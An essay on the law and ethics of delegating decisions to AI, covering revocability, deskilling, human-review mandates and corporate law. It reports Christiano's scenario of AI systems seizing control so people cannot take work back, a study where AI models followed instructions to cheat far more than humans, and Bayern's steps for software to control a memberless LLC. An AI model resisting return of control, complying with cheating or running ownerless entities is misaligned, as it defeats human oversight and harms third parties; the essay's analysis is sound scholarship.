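According to Ellerman, Nozick reportedly had second thoughts about inalienable rights late in life, but he never developed a theory to replace his earlier one. In 2001 Nozick told Sanchez, in *Robert Nozick's Final Interview*, that he was still a libertarian, though "no longer as hardcore". They did not discuss self-sale.

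Long, a libertarian, rejects slavery contracts. He thinks a person's right not to be coerced rests on other people's obligation to deal with her by persuasion rather than force, and she can't cancel that obligation by signing a contract. This makes it hard to see how any contract could bind, so he borrows an answer from the legal theorist Randy Barnett. Someone who takes money for a job and then refuses to do it must return the money and pay damages, but nobody may force him to do the work. Even a man who sold his obedience for life could quit at any time, as long as he repaid the price and paid any damages.

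The same rule would suit the saver. Suppose a provider pays her $600 for a ten-year commitment and she wants to leave after four years. She would have to return the $600 and cover the provider's loss. That is fair to the provider, and it keeps leaving affordable, which a $20,000 cancellation penalty would not. Someone who cares about freedom of contract can accept this because the contract still has consequences. Someone who shares Nozick's view will not, and can fairly say that signing away a pension is much less serious than signing away a life. The comparison with slavery does little to answer him. Mill's point about experience is a better answer because it also applies to small permanent commitments.

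### When the contract is not the obstacle

The lifetime contract is an example of legal irrevocability, where a legal document prevents the delegator from taking the decision back. A trust could do the same if its deed made one AI system the sole manager of a family's money and gave nobody the power to replace it. The trust would also bind heirs who never agreed to it, so its founder could not defend it simply as a choice about his own affairs.

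Delegation can also be irrevocable in practice, when the delegator is free to cancel but can no longer manage without the agent. Even if a court releases her from the contract, she may have forgotten how to do the work, or the people who used to do it for her may have found other jobs.

Mill's argument from experience extends to this case. Suppose a shop owner discovers that his agent's purchasing earns him $15,000 a year less than his own would, and he plans to keep the shop for three more years. Taking the work back would gain him $45,000, minus the cost of switching. If he has delegated for only six months, switching costs $5,000, so he takes the work back. If he has delegated for five years, he has let his buyer go and lost touch with his suppliers, and switching would cost $60,000, so he keeps an agent he regrets having. His staying with the agent is then poor evidence that it serves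 him well, even though no contract binds him.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano gave two reasons why a whole society might find it hard to take work back from AI. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have nothing comparable to switch to, and opting out may become a very hard coordination problem. Second, the AI systems may be able to stop people from taking the work back. He imagined 10 billion humans living alongside 100 billion AI systems of about human ability. If people then discovered that things were going badly, the systems might already have taken control of whatever people would need to give the work to anyone else. He thought a gradual decline was more likely than open conflict. He compared humanity to a rich person who keeps giving orders to subordinates, finds that nothing happens, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

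The shop owner's case suggests that the lack of an efficient alternative is already a familiar problem on a small scale. Resistance by AI systems is predicted for much more powerful systems whose aims conflict with ours, and a saver with one pension agent contributes almost nothing to that danger. But if such systems could refuse to give a decision back, delegating to them would be a permanent grant whatever the contract said, and Mill's reasons for distrusting permanent grants would apply.

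### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets, so he is poorly prepared when he is most needed. AI agents add to the problem by producing plans and actions faster than anyone can properly review them. Users who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. In research the paper cites, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

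Much of this evidence does not show that people lost skills. The programmers supervised badly, but they may have been as good at programming as ever. Another cited study used EEG and found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't establish that they later wrote worse without one. Other evidence comes from users' own reports that their attention fades.

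*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured performance more directly, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The AI also only assisted the doctors, who still made the decisions. If the result holds up, a few months of AI assistance can weaken a skill that doctors use every week.

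Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The second argument is less convincing by itself, since a better agent may need less supervision, but they cite research in which improving models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

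If they are right, the evidence counts against requiring people to approve each decision. A compulsory approval button is already a poor way to train judgement, and it may also dull the attention of whoever has to press it all day. Their own proposals include regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and planted errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. An organisation can do all of these and still delegate. The case for requiring them by law is strongest where someone else suffers if nobody can take over, as in a hospital. The saver may reasonably decide not to keep in practice. She never knew much about bonds, and if she tires of her agent she can buy an index fund or hire an adviser. The law already lets people lose other skills, such as mental arithmetic.

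### A right to take decisions back

These arguments support a right to end a delegation without undue hardship, whatever the delegator signed. They also support refusing to enforce lifelong grants of authority, or at least letting an independent party undo them. The right would be of little use to a shop owner whose supplier records existed only in his agent's software, so the law could also require providers to hand over such records in a usable form. A competent adult loses very little under these rules, because she can keep delegating for as long as she likes.

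A saver who can switch her agent off on Monday and choose her own funds on Tuesday has not given up the decision for good, so Mill's reasons for distrusting permanent commitments don't apply to her. Those reasons support laws that protect her ability to change her mind. A ban on delegation would instead make the choice for her, so it needs some other justification.

Her right to cancel does depend on having an alternative to go back to. If nearly everyone delegates, human advisers may go out of business, leaving a saver who wants one with nobody to hire. No change to her own contract can prevent that, because it results from what other people do with their pensions.

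## Does the objection hold when the decision is about someone else?

An employer who lets an AI agent dismiss staff can't raise the same objection as the saver. Her objection assumed that the decision mainly affects her and that the law overrides her choice for her own good. When an employer delegates a dismissal, the worker bears most of the loss, and a law that makes the employer check first is for the worker's benefit. The employer therefore gets little support from the harm principle, which protects people who risk their own interests.

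The employer can reply that in California, as in most of the United States, he may ordinarily dismiss a worker without giving a reason. If he may do so on a whim, it seems odd to forbid him from doing so on a machine's recommendation. But this shows only that the worker has no general right to keep the job. The worker may still have a fair claim not to lose it through a mistake that nobody checked for.

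### California's rule on dismissals

California turned that claim into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to public and private employers. It covers automated decision systems, meaning software that uses AI, machine learning or statistics to produce scores, classifications or recommendations that assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

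The central clause forbids employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on it primarily must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee.

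An employer who relied primarily on the system must also give the worker a written notice when telling him the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate. It must also name a person to contact. The worker can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

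Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that he complied with the act or did not primarily rely on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, which gives workers no separate right to sue. But according to The National Law Review (2026), some will probably try to sue under another California law that lets employees pursue labour-code penalties.

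Under this act, Andon Labs could not have let its agent Luna dismiss the shop worker on its own. A person would have had to check the attendance records to confirm that he had been late so often. He would probably still have lost his job, but the reviewer might have noticed that Luna had lost track of its own policy and asked whether anyone had ever told the worker what the policy was.

The act forbids employers to delegate dismissals but lets them take an AI system's advice. They can still let an agent set rotas, prices and stock levels. They lose the freedom to dismiss someone without anybody looking at the case, which is a small loss for most of them.

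State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it was meant to protect workers. In the California State Senate's *California lawmakers try — again — to put restrictions on use of ‘robo bosses’*, he complains that employers are adopting AI with no safeguards "to prevent harm to workers". Protecting workers is not a paternalistic reason for restricting employers. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) also quotes him as wanting AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans". Keeping AI under human control could justify restricting delegation even where no worker suffers, so that aim needs a separate defence.

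### Why Newsom vetoed the earlier bill

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. It too would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but he did not give the freedom to delegate as a reason for the veto. The National Law Review quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and did not directly address misuse. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming privacy regulations partially covered some uses.

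SB 7 would have regulated hiring and promotion as well, according to HR Dive. It also covered independent contractors and required notice before an employer used a system, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards. Legislators narrowed SB 947 further over successive drafts, which are collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). They removed workers' own right to sue and their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. They also removed "deactivation" decisions, by which a company cuts a worker off from its app, from the bill.

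The ban on sole reliance survived these changes, which suggests it was the least controversial part. The cuts are harder to defend by the act's own reasoning. A driver who loses access to an app through a computer error may lose his income just as an employee can, and a rejected applicant loses the chance to earn one. If human review is required because a decision badly affects someone who did not choose the delegation, that reason applies to both the driver and the applicant.

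### Georgia's rule on denials of health cover

The Georgia General Assembly took the same approach to health insurance in *Senate Bill 444* (2026). The bill lets insurers' reviewers use AI to help decide whether to cover a treatment. But an AI system may not issue a denial to a patient until a human has carried out a review in which a clinical peer (a suitably qualified clinician) takes part. The system may never supersede that clinician's judgement. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

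State senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a doctor who sponsored the bill, told WSB Radio that insurers may use AI but that a person must take part in any decision to refuse a patient treatment. Other states have passed similar laws. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes a growing trend, and an earlier survey covered six states in the first quarter of the year.

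The Georgia rule and California's act require a human only where the decision would hurt the person it is about. In Georgia, an insurer can pay a claim without human approval, and in California, nobody has to corroborate a system's conclusion that an employee should stay. The reviewer can stop a denial or a dismissal. The delegator pays for the review and for any mistakes the reviewer makes in the person's favor, such as approving treatment that the insurer should not have covered. Policyholders will probably pay some of that through their premiums.

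### Does a human reviewer help?

A law can avoid paternalism and still do little for the people it is meant to protect. As an invented example, suppose an employer's AI agent dismisses 200 people a year, ten of them by mistake. Having a person review each dismissal would cost $150 per case, or $30,000 a year. Each mistaken dismissal costs the worker $20,000, and the employer spends $2,000 finding a replacement.

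| Mistakes the reviewer catches | Cost of review | Employer saves | Workers save | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | +$80,000 |
| 1 of 10 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |

The employer loses money on the review in both rows, so he won't pay for it unless the law makes him. The saver bore the costs of delegating, so her decision to delegate was some evidence that it was worthwhile. The employer's decision isn't evidence of this, because the worker bears most of the cost of an error. Still, the mandate does more good than harm in this example only if the reviewer catches at least two of the ten mistakes.

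There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers will manage this. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that an algorithm is bad at something people do well, such as noticing unusual circumstances, and adds a person to do it without considering how the two affect each other. The algorithm may work too fast for the person to form a view, or the person may defer to it because it is usually right. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to monitor a system installed because it outperforms them.

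A badly placed human can make the whole system worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators therefore took steps that uncovered the core, and part of it melted. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found that the automated flight-control system was flawed and that training materials had not told pilots enough about it.

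Crootof and her co-authors base their argument on cases like these and on earlier research, and they take no side on whether people should delegate decisions. The comparison with dismissals is also imperfect. The operators and pilots had minutes to act and could cause a disaster by acting wrongly. A reviewer under the California act has more time and can only block a dismissal, so he can hardly make the decision worse for the worker. The greater danger is that the review falsely reassures the worker. Even if the reviewer approves forty cases in a morning, the worker gets a notice stating that a human corroborated the output, and may drop a complaint he would have won.

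Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers decide what the human is there to do. That job might be to correct errors, treat the person affected with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down, and each needs different conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs time, relevant knowledge and information that the machine did not have. Georgia addresses the need for knowledge by requiring a clinician. California's act sets no minimum time or training and no limit on caseload, and it lets the reviewer work from the same data as the system. If a faulty badge reader recorded a worker as late, a reviewer who checks only its records will repeat the error. The act also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as The National Law Review points out, so an employer may claim that the AI was only one factor and skip the review.

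### Is a human decision valuable in itself?

Some people would want a human to decide about them even if the human made more mistakes. Many governments have backed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. *The right to human decision* lists the European Union, the United States and China among them.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines whether people should have a right to a human decision from the state, which increasingly uses machine learning in decisions about welfare and bail. He considers several grounds, including a person's interest in taking part in decisions about her and in hearing the reasons for them, and finds that none supports a general right. Human minds are hard to inspect too, and an official who refuses a benefit may give a reason that was not the real one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his alternative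 as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq even thinks the evidence tentatively favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply to such arguments in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that the flaws of human decision-making do not by themselves show that machines would do better, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The late worker might have been caring for a sick parent. A manager who heard that might have changed his shifts, but a system given only clock-in times could not have taken the parent into account.

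This is a good reason to let the worker explain himself, but having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that he can. SB 947 does not require anyone to speak to the worker before dismissing him. Interviews are optional, and the notice comes with the decision. A law that gave him a hearing would protect this interest better, and the employer could then use an AI system to help weigh his answer. If the point is for a person to deliver the bad news face to face, the law could require that directly too. Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision therefore seem right, although they leave room for more specific rights that a machine may be unable to satisfy.

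### A claim to the machine's decision

If the point is to protect the person affected by a decision, they may sometimes be better off with no human involved. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that where AI outperforms people, the law should recognise a right to demand automation and a duty to provide it. Lobel objects that lawmakers judge AI by its failures without comparing it with the humans it would replace. She wants them to compare the two on accuracy, safety, how many people each can serve, how well anyone can explain or trace a decision, how each improves and who is liable.

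Lobel's main example is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Its supporters wanted to protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers and also presented it as a safety measure. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with him that a human who can override the truck might make the roads less safe. Aviation already has a rule of the kind she favours, which lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

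Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but we can't infer from it how many of those crashes a machine would have avoided or what new ones it would cause. A better result is also easier to define for a truck than for a dismissal. Everyone on the road wants fewer crashes, but an employer's agent might excel at cutting labour costs, which the worker has no reason to demand.

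Still, the general argument is sound, and it is also a problem for people who support mandates in order to preserve human decision-making. When a decision is mainly about someone else, the decision-maker's wish to make it personally or to delegate it counts for little. An employer who wants to choose whom to dismiss has no stronger claim over the worker's job than one who wants to delegate the choice. If an AI system made fewer mistakes and showed less favouritism, the worker could reasonably object to an employer who insisted on deciding personally because he found it meaningful.

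### Delegation and dishonesty

An AI system might decide as well as a person and still harm third parties, if handing over the decision changes what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls, reported each one, and earned as many cents as the number they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

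In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program. Those who delegated instructed the program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
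|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. People can't avoid seeing themselves that way when they write "if the roll is 2, report 6", but they can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie.

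The dial figure is easy to misread because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy. Setting it one notch short of that counted as partial cheating, but the difference remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of dishonesty. The stakes were only a few cents, and no particular person lost from the lies.

In a later experiment, cheating did have a victim. Participants earned money from a sorting task and then had to report their income, and 35% of whatever was declared went to the Red Cross. This time they wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. On average, they wanted the AI to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than the human (85.0%). In the die-roll version there was no clear difference. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions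 to cheat fully, while the AI models obeyed about 60% to 95%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current models may obey at different rates. The results for participants' own choices are less likely to be out of date.

Some of the effect comes from delegating at all, whether to a person or a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an earlier experiment in which people who had to choose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give least away. But the paper itself reports that delegating to artificial agents fostered prosocial behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating may help people in this game commit to contributing their part.

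If an employer gives an agent a broad instruction such as "keep staffing costs down", it may select people on sick leave for dismissal, which he might never have ordered explicitly. A reviewer who looks at each case could catch that, but Köbis and colleagues did not test an approval step. They recommend that designers avoid interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will carry out their wishes, and always leave people the option not to delegate. Lawmakers can also hold the employer responsible for what his agent does. SB 947 does this in part by separately forbidding employers to use an automated system to violate labour or civil rights law.

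### When the person affected wants the machine

The worker and the patient never agreed to let a machine decide about them, but a therapy client may ask for AI therapy. In August 2025 Illinois adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the client consents, for support such as notes on recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025.

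The Illinois client can agree to the note-taking, but her consent cannot make AI therapy lawful. Suppose she has compared the options and prefers the AI, because she can't afford weekly sessions or is too ashamed to tell another person what she wants to discuss. Although the treatment is about her, she is not a third party, because she chose the delegation. The consequences fall mainly on her, and the law overrides her choice for her own good, so the liberty objection applies almost as strongly to her as to the saver. Illinois fines the company and not the client, but the act is still paternalistic, in the form Dworkin called impure paternalism. The state's licensing department also presented the act as protecting therapists' jobs. That reason isn't paternalistic, but it would mean that people who need help go without it for the benefit of those who sell it.

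Illinois has a better soft-paternalist case than a lawmaker who wants to restrict pension agents. People often look for therapy when they are least able to judge it, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may feel helpful to someone who is getting worse. If that person is suicidal, relying on the chatbot may be an irreversible mistake. But many clients are not in that condition. A man who wants help with his fear of flying can understand a warning as well as the saver can, and the act treats him the same as a client in crisis.

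The act may also push some clients towards worse products. It removes products sold as therapy, which are the ones companies would have most reason to test for that purpose. But it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it doesn't stop anyone from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

Other laws raise similar conflicts. ITPro reports that in the same week as SB 947, Newsom signed a law banning lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI. It protects a client who thinks she is paying for a lawyer's judgement, but it could also stop a client from knowingly choosing AI work when she can't afford anything else. Lobel criticises a California law that prevents drivers from opting in to AI safety monitoring through their insurers. A careful driver who would accept the monitoring for a lower premium has a complaint much like the therapy client's.

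The rules on dismissals and denials of health cover rarely create this conflict. A patient who trusts the AI more than the insurer's doctors loses nothing under Georgia's rule if the AI approves her treatment, and few patients would insist on letting it refuse them. A worker might agree to be dismissed without review in return for higher pay, but his consent is less convincing than the client's if he can't get the job without giving it. A union can waive SB 947 under certain conditions, but an individual worker cannot.

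Defenders of the Illinois act can point out that the state already forbids unlicensed people to practise therapy, even when the client knows the therapist has no licence. Anyone who accepts licensing accepts that consent is not always enough. But a person can train and pass the licensing examinations, while Illinois offers no examination for AI systems. The client therefore could not lawfully buy therapy from an AI system even if trials showed that it helped people like her more than a licensed therapist did.

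## Do firms have a freedom to delegate?

Illinois fines the company that offers AI therapy, but the act overrides the client's wishes. A company can also object on its own behalf. Suppose a supermarket chain wants AI agents to set its prices, and a human-involvement mandate requires a manager to approve each price. The chain can complain that the state is telling it how to run its business, whether or not customers care who sets the prices.

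The saver could argue that the money, the risk and the free evenings were hers. The chain is a business with no free time of its own, so its claim has to rest on its owners' liberty, freedom of contract, or the benefits of leaving businesses alone.

### The owners' liberty

The shop owner has the strongest claim of this kind. He works in the shop, his savings are in it, and how he runs it is a large part of how he lives. Turning it into a company to limit his liability doesn't make him care about it less. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), which let a family's chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for insurance covering certain contraceptives. The majority treated the company's religious freedom as a way of protecting the people who owned and controlled it.

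The argument weakens as ownership spreads. Someone who holds the supermarket chain through an index fund may own a few dollars' worth of it. She doesn't know who sets the prices and has already left such decisions to the directors. A mandate might slightly reduce her return, but it wouldn't change how she lives. If a million shareholders lost $3 each, the $3 million total would be a real loss, but a financial one, of the kind legislatures impose whenever they raise a tax or tighten a fire code.

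The chain can't claim autonomy for itself either. Its directors can reflect on their desires and develop character by choosing, but the company has no desires or character apart from those of the people in it. Its owners can split it in two or close it without wronging it. If a mandate wrongs anyone here, it wrongs particular people, and whoever objects to the mandate has to say who they are and what they lose.

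### Freedom of contract

The chain usually gets its agent from a supplier, so a mandate also affects a deal between two willing parties. In his 1984 essay "In Defense of the Contract at Will", the legal scholar Richard Epstein called freedom of contract an aspect of individual liberty, as much as freedom of speech or the choice of a spouse. He was defending employment that either side can end at any time for any reason.

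A more careful version comes from the contract scholars Alan Schwartz and Simone Sepe. Their *Freedom of Contract at Common Law* defends the courts' traditional practice of enforcing a contract if the parties are informed, competent and uncoerced, and if carrying it out would impose no costs on outsiders. Under those conditions, each party believes it got the best deal available in its circumstances. Their *Generalizing Freedom of Contract* starts from the premise that a liberal state leaves people free to pursue their projects unless it can justify a constraint. On this view, the legislature has to justify barring the chain from using an agent, even if the chain gives no reason for wanting one.

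Soft paternalism also has less force against a firm than against a first-time investor. Sepe's *Freedom of Contract, Commercial Rationality, and State Cooperation* answers the objection that some merchants are too unsophisticated to do without protection by appealing to commercial rationality, a standard based on a merchant's capacity to learn from experience and adjust. A supermarket that loses money on its agent's pricing will find out at the end of the quarter, while a first-time investor may not find out about her losses until she retires.

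But the condition about outsiders rules out much of what the chain wants. Under it, employers have little ground for delegating dismissals, because mistakes harm the worker. The condition presumably doesn't cover rivals who lose customers, since otherwise hardly any contract would meet it.

The other difficulty is that a contract to buy a tool doesn't settle how the buyer may use it. A haulier may freely buy a lorry but must still keep to the speed limit. Many of the rules that Schwartz and Sepe (2026) oppose in *Deregulating Contracts* restrict the terms of the deal itself, such as rules that stop businesses from choosing their own damages for breach or deciding how they may later change an agreement. A human-involvement mandate can leave those terms alone. The chain may still buy the agent on whatever terms it likes, but a manager must approve the prices.

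Other scholars defend contract by appeal to autonomy. Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller, whose theory appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024), hold that contract law is justified to the extent that it supports people's self-determination. Unberath (2012), in *Freedom of Contract*, similarly describes European law as letting people order their private affairs through agreements that the state enforces. These theories explain well why the saver should be able to hire an agent. They apply less well to a supermarket chain and a software company, since neither is a person working out how to live. In a 2003 article, Schwartz and Robert Scott argued that the law of contracts between firms should aim to maximise the parties' joint gains. If that is right, the chain's freedom of contract is valuable mainly for the gains it produces.

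### The benefits of free enterprise

Mill reached much the same view of business for a different reason. In *On Liberty* he called trade "a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests, and he concluded that society may in principle regulate it. He still favoured free trade, but on the ground that producers and sellers left to themselves generally supply cheaper and better goods. He considered this ground separate from the principle of individual liberty, though equally solid. The saver can therefore cite Mill's harm principle against a mandate, while the supermarket has to show that delegation does some good.

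Epstein makes the best-known modern case for leaving firms alone in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995). He argues that a few general rules about property, voluntary exchange and injury work better than detailed regulation. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to AI and quotes Epstein's claim that contract law can handle "the most rapid-fire innovations" if legislators don't clutter it with restraints. Dickinson thinks that lawmakers rarely know enough to predict how a technology will develop, and that rules written early are hard to revise. If a legislature in 2026 required a person to approve every price, it would be basing the rule on what AI agents do badly that year.

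Dickinson also expects the largest firms to shape new rules to their advantage, and small competitors to be least able to bear the cost. He cites the social network Bluesky, which stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. This is a problem for anyone who wants a mandate to protect small shopkeepers. A shopkeeper who sets his own prices already does what a mandate would require, but he might have to keep records to prove it, while a supermarket can pay someone to keep them.

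Customers could gain too. If agents let grocers cut their prices by 1%, a household that spends $6,000 a year on groceries saves $60. A shopkeeper who loses trade may value his way of working at far more than $60, but there are many more households than shopkeepers.

A claim based on benefits holds only while the benefits last. If the chain kept the savings, or if its agents learned to raise prices in step with its rivals' agents, the argument would count against delegation. Dickinson would leave such problems to general laws against fraud and injury, which already apply to new technologies. Those laws work best when someone has wrongly caused a loss to an identifiable person. No single firm's decision to delegate causes the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so no customer or rival could sue over it.

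### *Lochner* and *West Coast Hotel*

For about thirty years American businesses had a constitutional version of this freedom. New York's Bakeshop Act limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty a week, and the state convicted Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner, of letting an employee work longer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law, and the majority held that this liberty included the freedom to buy and sell labour.

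The majority accepted that a state could restrict working hours to protect health, but did not believe this law really did so. It reasoned that bakers were as intelligent as other workers and "in no sense wards of the State". This is close to the liberty objection, since the state had overruled terms that competent adults had agreed on. Justice Harlan, dissenting, pointed to evidence that long hours in hot, dusty bakeries ruined bakers' health. Justice Holmes objected that the Constitution did not adopt any particular economic theory.

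Even then, the Court was unsure that a company could make this claim. In *Northwestern National Life Insurance Co. v. Riggs* (1906), it remarked that this liberty belonged to natural persons, not artificial ones, although companies later won cases on the same ground.

This constitutional freedom largely ended with *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington state, sued the hotel that employed her because it had paid her less than the state's minimum wage for women, $14.50 for a 48-hour week. The hotel relied on freedom of contract. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for another five-to-four majority, answered that the Constitution protects liberty but does not mention freedom of contract, and that a legislature may reasonably restrict liberty in the interests of the community. The majority also noted that if employers paid too little to live on, taxpayers had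 to make up the difference.

Courts have since upheld almost any economic regulation for which they can imagine a sensible reason. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, even though an optician could often do the job without one. The Court thought the law might be wasteful in many cases, but upheld it because the legislature could have had reasons for it. A law that made a manager approve an agent's prices would look very similar, and a company that challenged California's rule on AI dismissals as a breach of its freedom of contract would almost certainly lose.

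The Constitution also bars states from impairing existing contracts, but that protection is weak too. Landlords and brokers relied on it, and on free speech, to challenge a New York City law that stops landlords' brokers from charging tenants fees. They told the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the law made their existing agreements unenforceable. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NYC Law Blocking Broker Fees For Tenants* reports that the court let the law stand for now because the city had cited legitimate interests. A chain with five years left on its software contract could make the same argument and would probably do no better.

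Epstein thinks the Court went wrong in 1937. His moral argument doesn't depend on what the Court decided, because judges can leave economic policy to elected legislatures without thinking those legislatures always choose well. But a firm that wants a court to protect its freedom to delegate now has to describe it as something other than freedom of contract.

### Humans on the board

Company law already mandates human involvement. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board and requires every director to be a natural person. Shareholders can't waive this, even unanimously. The full board must make some decisions itself, such as whether to recommend a merger to shareholders, and can't delegate them even to a committee of directors.

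In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL was in effect an observer whose analysis the human directors agreed to consider. Delaware's statute allows something similar, because it protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. But the statute describes those experts as persons, so directors who rely on software might be safer if a human adviser has checked the output.

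Directors also have to pay attention. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves. Delaware's legislature soon let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness, and most large companies did. Delaware law therefore ensures that people sit on the board, but it does much less to ensure that they consider their decisions carefully.

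Below the board, managers have wide freedom to delegate. The supermarket's directors can let its managers hand the pricing of 30,000 products to AI without breaking company law. Still, Delaware's requirement counts against the idea that a company has a natural right to organise its decisions as it likes. A company exists because a statute lets people create one, and its shareholders have protection from its debts that they couldn't get by agreement among themselves. If the legislature may decide who can govern a company, it is hard to see why it may not also decide which of the company's decisions a person must make.

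Owners who dislike these rules can choose another form. The policy of Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, or LLCs, is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". An LLC doesn't need a board, and its members can write their own rules for running it. They can even agree that its managers owe them no duty of loyalty, although they can't remove the duty to perform the agreement in good faith. Under the statute, managers are supposed to be persons, but this includes other companies, and nothing obviously stops the members from agreeing that the manager must do whatever a certain program recommends.

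### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern took this freedom to its limit in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and a later article. He argued that existing law may already let software run a company with nobody behind it. The method takes four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever an AI system decides.
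3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The AI system would still not be a legal person, but it would control one. It could hold property, sign contracts and bring lawsuits in the company's name. The fourth step is the most doubtful. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and in Delaware the last member's representative must agree to continue it. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override such a rule in some states. He has also suggested avoiding it with two LLCs, each of which is the other's only member. A judge might well reject either arrangement, since legislators plainly expected an LLC to have people behind it somewhere.

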